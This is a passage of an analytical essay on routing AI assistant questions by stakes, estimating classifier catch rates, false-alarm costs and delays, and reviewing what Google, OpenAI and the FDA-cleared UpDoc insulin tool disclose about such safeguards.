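|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82 | 78 |
| 95% | 46 | 41 |
| 99% | 17 | 12 |
| 99.5% | 14 | 9 |
| 99.9% | 11 | 6 |

Halving p(high) requires about 22,000 clean test questions instead of 10,950, and the classifier must still catch about 99.3% of high-stakes queries. Even if the upper tier never failed, the classifier would have to catch 98.6%.

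The formula also underestimates the failure rate if the two kinds of error tend to occur on the same questions. For example, both the classifier and the answering model may misinterpret an unusual description of a heart attack. If p(low) is 5% on the missed questions, the real failure rate at r = 0.95 is about ten times the limit. Developers should measure p(low) on questions that the classifier has missed, not on typical ones.

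The developer could also improve the lower tier, which may be easier than perfecting the classifier. With p(high) at half the limit and r at 95%, the system meets its target if p(low) is no higher than about 1 in 350, almost the same as the lower tier's limit for minor questions. The developer would have to test the lower-tier setup on high-stakes questions it isn't meant to receive, to show that it handles misrouted questions about heart attacks as well as it handles questions about rashes.

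### Finding out how many it misses

In principle, the developer can verify a 99.3% catch rate with only about 435 independent upper-tier conversations, by the 3/n rule, if the classifier misses none of them. Choosing those conversations is the difficult part. People who write test conversations think of the cases they already know about, as did the people who trained the classifier, so the tests may leave out the same cases that the training did.

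Each log entry should record the classifier's score, the tier, the versions of the classifier and the model, the checks that ran, what the user finally received, and whether a person overrode the software. Without these details, an auditor who finds a bad answer can't tell whether the classifier failed to send a high-stakes question to the upper tier or the upper tier mishandled it, and the two faults need different repairs.

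Only 500 of the roughly 941,000 questions the lower tier handles each day are misses, so reviewers who read at random would need to read nearly 1,900 conversations, on average, to find one. They would find misses faster by focusing on conversations that scored just below the threshold, but the classifier can also give a dangerous question a very low score, so some of the sample must come from the bottom of the range. Hospital reports and user complaints may uncover misses that reviewers could not have found from the scores.

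Reviewers also have to agree on what counts as a miss. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses to conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide were desirable. Judging a tier is a different task and may be easier, as Ana and Ben found with chest pain. But if reviewers disagree about even 2% of upper-tier conversations, the gap between a 98% and a 99.3% catch rate mostly reflects who reviewed the conversations.

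### False alarms, delay and cost

Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more dangerous questions but also escalates more harmless ones. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the example assistant needlessly escalates 49,500 of its 990,000 lower-tier questions a day. It also escalates 9,500 correctly, so only about 16% of the 59,000 escalated questions belong in the upper tier.

When the danger is rarer, a much smaller share of flagged messages is genuine. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. With the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, fewer than one flagged message in 100 would be genuine. In a footnote, the company compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

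Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Moving an upper-tier question to the right setup prevents, on average, this many serious harms:

(0.02 − 0.00027) × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002

If preventing a serious harm is worth, say, $1 million, then escalating an upper-tier question is worth about $200. An automated check that costs ten cents in computing and waiting time is worth running whenever the chance that the question is upper-tier exceeds 1 in 2,000. A clinician's review that costs $10, if it does as much good, is worth it only when that chance exceeds 1 in 20. The system should therefore use separate thresholds, running automated checks on slight suspicion and calling a clinician only when the evidence is stronger.

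Common Sense Media argues that offering crisis resources to someone who doesn't need them does no harm, so a system should aim for vigilance rather than precision. This is persuasive for a helpline number at the end of a reply, but less so when a false alarm leads to a refusal, a trip to the emergency department or a switch to an assistant the user didn't choose. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes paying customers who were angry that ChatGPT moved them to a more conservative model whenever a subject became emotionally or legally sensitive. If enough of them learn to hide what they are talking about, a very cautious classifier could catch fewer real cases than a less cautious one.

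Delay can be dangerous too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI cut back its general router, which sent hard questions to slower models, partly because reasoning models can take minutes and the wait reduced the number of daily users. A person with chest pain shouldn't wait minutes while the assistant checks whether five models give the same answer. The assistant can show fixed emergency advice immediately, then use the slower checks to decide what to add.

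OpenAI seems to have had the same problem with its safety routing. It first sent conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In an October 2025 safety document, it said it would send many of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, so that people got help sooner. It could do this because it had trained the faster model to handle distress better, which is the same remedy as lowering p(low).

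### What Google discloses

For years, Google has applied a stricter standard to topics that could significantly affect people's health, finances or safety, which it calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics. These clearly include advice on when to go to the emergency room, but not advice on how often to wash jeans.

According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), AI Overviews have to meet an "even higher bar" for support from reliable sources on topics covered by the standard, and on many of them they tell people when to consult an expert or verify the information. AI Overviews are supposed to appear only when Google has high confidence in the answer, and not on highly sensitive or dangerous subjects. AI Mode, then still an experiment, was designed to show ordinary links instead when confidence was low or when a search suggested that someone was at risk of self-harm.

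These amount to a stakes classifier, a source check and a rule for abstention. But the document gives no figures for how often Google recognises a high-stakes question, how strict its standard for answers is, or how often an answer that meets that standard is wrong. Gregory reports that a Guardian investigation found Google was playing down warnings that its medical answers might be wrong.

Common Sense Media ran tests from May to July 2026 that included 214 mental health prompts per feature. The testers judged that each of these prompts clearly called for a crisis line or a medical referral.

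| Subject of the prompts | AI Overview gave a referral | AI Mode gave a referral |
|---|---|---|
| All mental health topics | 58% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |
| Substance use | 63% | 77% |

For suicidal thoughts, AI Mode gave a referral in 96% of cases, while AI Overview responded to 71% of explicit statements and only about half of indirect ones. The same company ran both features, and the much safer one was a click away from AI Overview, which appears automatically and which users can't turn off.

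None of these percentages can be used as the value of r. The testers chose the prompts and saw only the final response, so a missing referral could mean that Google's software didn't recognise the danger, or that it did and still answered badly. Google has since said that it made changes to address some of the prompts. Still, the gap between 58% and the roughly 99% that the formula requires is too large for the choice of test questions to explain.

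### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the router's choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed and any explicit request to think hard. The router was trained on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and measured correctness.

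A router of this kind mainly estimates how hard a question is, and difficulty is a poor guide to stakes. "My chest hurts. Should I go to the emergency department?" is an easy question that most models answer well, but a wrong answer could be dangerous. A puzzle about prime numbers is hard, but a wrong answer hurts nobody. A developer who reused a difficulty router to assign tiers would therefore give more computing to the puzzle than to the question about chest pain.

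The safety routing that OpenAI announced the next month was closer to a stakes classifier, because it reacted to signs of acute distress whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI has published results on how its models respond to people in distress, but not on how often the router recognises them. On more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI says are deliberately harder than ordinary use, an updated GPT-5 gave the desired kind of response 91% of the time, up from 77%. These tests measure the model after a conversation has reached it, so they help estimate p(high) but not r.

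OpenAI says in its May 2026 figures that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 16% in those involving harm to others. It also doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The company did test the safety summaries that later conversations rely on. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factuality, so some of them probably contain mistakes.

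The 2025 results also describe products that no longer exist in that form. OpenAI retired both GPT-4o and the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026. A public record of a classifier's performance would need dated, repeated tests, as the model's own benchmarks do.

More recent outside tests are discouraging. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, covers more than 4,000 prompts from before and after OpenAI introduced a mode for teenagers in August. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers thought necessary.

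The mode also sends alerts to parents, which is a form of routing to a person. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. They received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Common Sense Media infers that the alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager says. If so, the design limits false alarms by making the tier hard to raise, and a teenager who mentions suicide once gets the least protection. The institute that ran the tests gets some of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it reviews, but says it has full control over its findings.

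### How UpDoc avoids the problem

UpDoc, the insulin tool that the FDA cleared in December 2025, doesn't need a general stakes classifier because every conversation concerns the same dangerous function. The company built the product so that the conversational part doesn't set the dose.

A health professional first sets up a plan for an adult with type 2 diabetes, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the method for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text. According to the clearance documents (FDA, 2025), a separate clinical component calculates the next dose from this plan. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the system doesn't try to interpret it, but locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

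The FDA's decision summary for UpDoc does not mention a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* infers the model's role partly from a patent, and the law firm McGuireWoods describes UpDoc as software that uses patient-facing language models.

The design prevents the model from inventing a dose, but the software still has to pass numbers from the conversation to the calculator. If a patient says "one hundred and eighteen" and the software records 180, the protocol will calculate the dose from the wrong reading. The limits on the maximum dose and on how much it can change at once reduce the damage. Reading the number back to the patient would catch many such errors before they caused harm.

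There is no public data on how often the conversation component makes this kind of mistake. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists both clinical studies and non-clinical performance as "Not applicable". The agency relied on software documentation and on studies in which patients and professionals showed they could use the product safely. It accepted this evidence because UpDoc has the same intended use as an earlier insulin calculator, even though that calculator had no voice or chat interface.

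The approved plan for future changes sets stricter requirements for the calculator and its data connections. UpDoc may add languages, insulin products and ways of entering data without a new application, but it has to keep the dosing logic deterministic and pass every automated test. Imported data has to match manually entered values exactly. A general assistant could use the same design for other dangerous functions, such as calculating appeal deadlines, by having the model collect the facts and a fixed table supply the date. It would still need a classifier to detect that the user had asked for a deadline.

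### Tiers at run time or one high standard

The classifier's misses are a serious argument for abandoning run-time tiers and holding the whole product to the upper tier's standard, because no question could then be put in the wrong tier. The comparison below assumes that the upper-tier setup uses ten times as much computing per question and refers 5% of its questions to a person.

| Per day | Run-time tiers | Everything in the upper tier |
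|---|---|---|
| Questions handled by the upper-tier setup | 59,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Computing cost (everything in the lower tier = 1) | 1.5 | 10 |
| Questions passed to a person | 2,950 | 50,000 |
| Failures on upper-tier questions | 12.6 | 2.7 |

The single standard prevents about ten failures a day, which would otherwise cause 36 serious harms a year. It also sends 50,000 questions a day to clinicians. At ten minutes each, answering them takes more than 8,000 hours a day, or about 1,000 clinicians working eight-hour shifts. Many of the questions would be about rashes, leaving the clinicians less time for patients with chest pain.

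Computing cost matters less than it first appears because the price of running a model of a given quality has been falling fast. If that price drops to a tenth of its present level, putting every question through the upper-tier setup will cost about what the lower tier costs now. The cost of clinicians won't fall that much, nor will users' impatience with refusals and delays.

This suggests separating the safeguards that cost the developer money from those that take people's time, instead of choosing between the two designs. Every question could get the stronger model, the source check and the automated second opinion as soon as the developer can afford them. The classifier would then control only the safeguards that take people's time, such as follow-up questions, long waits, refusals and human review. A heart attack question that the classifier missed would still go to a model that had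 passed tests on heart attacks. If that brought p(low) down from 1 in 50 to 1 in 350, a classifier that caught 95% would be good enough, provided that p(high) was half the limit.

A narrow product such as UpDoc has little reason to use run-time tiers, since nearly everything it does is dangerous. The case for them is strongest in a general assistant, where only 1% of questions need the strictest treatment, but the classifier also has the most ways to be wrong there. A developer adding health advice to such an assistant could start with every health question in the upper tier, including those about rashes, and move a function to a lower tier only after confirming from the logs that the classifier detects when a conversation about a rash turns into one about difficulty breathing.
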